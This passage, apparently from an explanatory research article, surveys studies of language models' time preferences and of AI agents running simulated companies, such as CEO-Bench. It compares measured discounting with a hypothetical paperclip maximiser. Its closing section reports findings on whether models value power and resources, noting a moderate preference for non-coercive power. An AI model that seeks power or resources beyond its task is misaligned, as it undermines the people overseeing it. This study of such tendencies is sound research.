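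Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in twelve models' choices between risky investments. The models ranked investments consistently, but moving an option in the list or adding a clearly worse one changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another. These shifts changed their choices only when they were nearly indifferent. Tests of patience measure the point of indifference, so they are especially sensitive to such effects.

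Some models have no clear discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not fit normal discounting, in which a larger premium makes waiting more attractive and a longer delay makes it less attractive. Even several models that reason before they answer did not fit it. Qwen3-4B and a reasoning version of Olmo3-7B often departed further from it than the Llama models did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

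They also asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years for an investor who needed the money within one to five years. The $20,000 was the right choice because only it could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on which option was presented first. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right at least 95 per cent of the time.

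### Running a business to a deadline

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple test that, unlike a questionnaire, requires a model to carry out a plan. At each of 20 steps, an agent can take 1 point and stop, or keep waiting for 2 points at the end. An agent that discounts exponentially should wait if its discount factor is above 0.966 per step. Once an exponential or hyperbolic discounter has started waiting, it should never give up, because the 2 points get closer while the 1 point is always available immediately. An agent that waits for ten steps and then takes the 1 point must have some other reason, such as copying other agents, or be choosing inconsistently.

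*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test that resembles the paperclip factory with a fixed final date. Models ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and were scored on their cash at the end. Spending on advertising and product development reduced cash immediately and brought in revenue weeks later.

| Agent | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankrupt runs | What happened in the best run |
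| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | Kept a small customer base into the final week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | Grew fastest, then had no customers by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | Grew early, then lost all its customers mid-simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 | Cut spending early to protect its cash |
| Program following fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not given | Concentrated on a few customer groups |

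None of the 16 models tested beat the simple program, and only the first three in the table ended any run with more than they started with. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that $2.2 billion was possible.

Like the factory's machines, the customer base has no value after the final date, so letting it shrink near the end is sensible. But Claude Opus 4.8 moved from growth to collecting revenue much too early. Claude Fable 5 timed the shift better. In code it wrote on day 469, it planned for weekly operating costs to fall from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks.

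Too much caution or poor forecasting explains Claude Opus 4.7's early spending cuts better than a high discount rate does. Only the final balance counted, so early cash mattered only as protection against bankruptcy.

The stronger models also invested differently. Claude Fable 5 put 88 per cent of its development spending into improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors were slower to copy. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51 per cent this way and Grok 4.20 spent 11 per cent.

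Chen and colleagues then shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models about the new deadline. No model they tested finished with more than its starting cash. With so little time, an agent should avoid investments that pay off too late, so long-term planning cannot be the models' only weakness.

The software around a model also affects how well it invests. The main test cleared the record of the model's actions every simulated week, so the model could follow a long plan only if it had written the plan in its notes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse when they ran inside their makers' coding tools, where they took fewer actions per simulated day.

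*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) reports similar difficulties in a simulated company that lasts 132 months. Only 16 per cent of runs by eleven models survived to the end, and larger models were not reliably better.

### What the choices are evidence of

A model that answers a questionnaire will never receive the money it chooses, and it was trained on a great deal of human writing about saving, borrowing and temptation. Its answers may therefore reflect what a person, or an AI, would be likely to say. In the experiment by Mazyaki and colleagues, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini made future-oriented choices when told to act as an AI assistant. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found that several models reproduced familiar human biases, and ask whether these come from structured internal representations or from matching patterns in text.

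A measured rate can therefore be a poor guide to what a model would do with resources of its own. An agent that discounted at GPT-5's measured rate of 4.9 per cent would build machines for about 986 of the paperclip factory's 1,000 years, but GPT-5's answers about a user's $100 are not evidence that it would do so.

Longer tasks show more of how models behave, but they make preferences harder to measure. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models play an unemployed worker who must either accept each wage offer or wait for a better one. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the choices imply a discount factor. The models chose less consistently than they did in simpler games, and their preferences were more fragile. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a single discount factor cannot describe an agent that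 looks one step ahead on some decisions and much further on others.

Researchers also can't infer a model's time preferences from the discount factor used in training. *Why wait?* notes that designers use this factor to make reinforcement learning agents impatient. But the factor applies to steps of the training task. When a model answers "A" for $100 now or "B" for $110 in a year, either answer takes one step, and any training reward for it arrives at the same time. A low discount factor therefore gives the model no direct reason to answer "A". None of these studies trained copies of one model with different discount factors and compared their choices, which could show whether the factor has an indirect effect.

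Other methods change a model's preferences more directly. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices matched the target closely. The same method might work for patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it ran. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, but stronger interventions made the model's writing worse.

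In some respects, larger models resemble the maximisers of the theory. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases sampled. When answering open questions, these models named the outcome they rated highest more than 60 per cent of the time. A true maximiser would always name that outcome, and it would do at least as well as a simple program at running a company if it could work out the program's rules.

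Larger models also came closer to valuing situations for what they lead to, which is the basis of any interest in resources. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with 20 short scenarios in which a starting situation made a good or bad outcome more likely. The models moderately favoured non-coercive power, but the more capable ones tended to be against coercive power. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would care about that difference only if coercion affected how many paperclips it could make.
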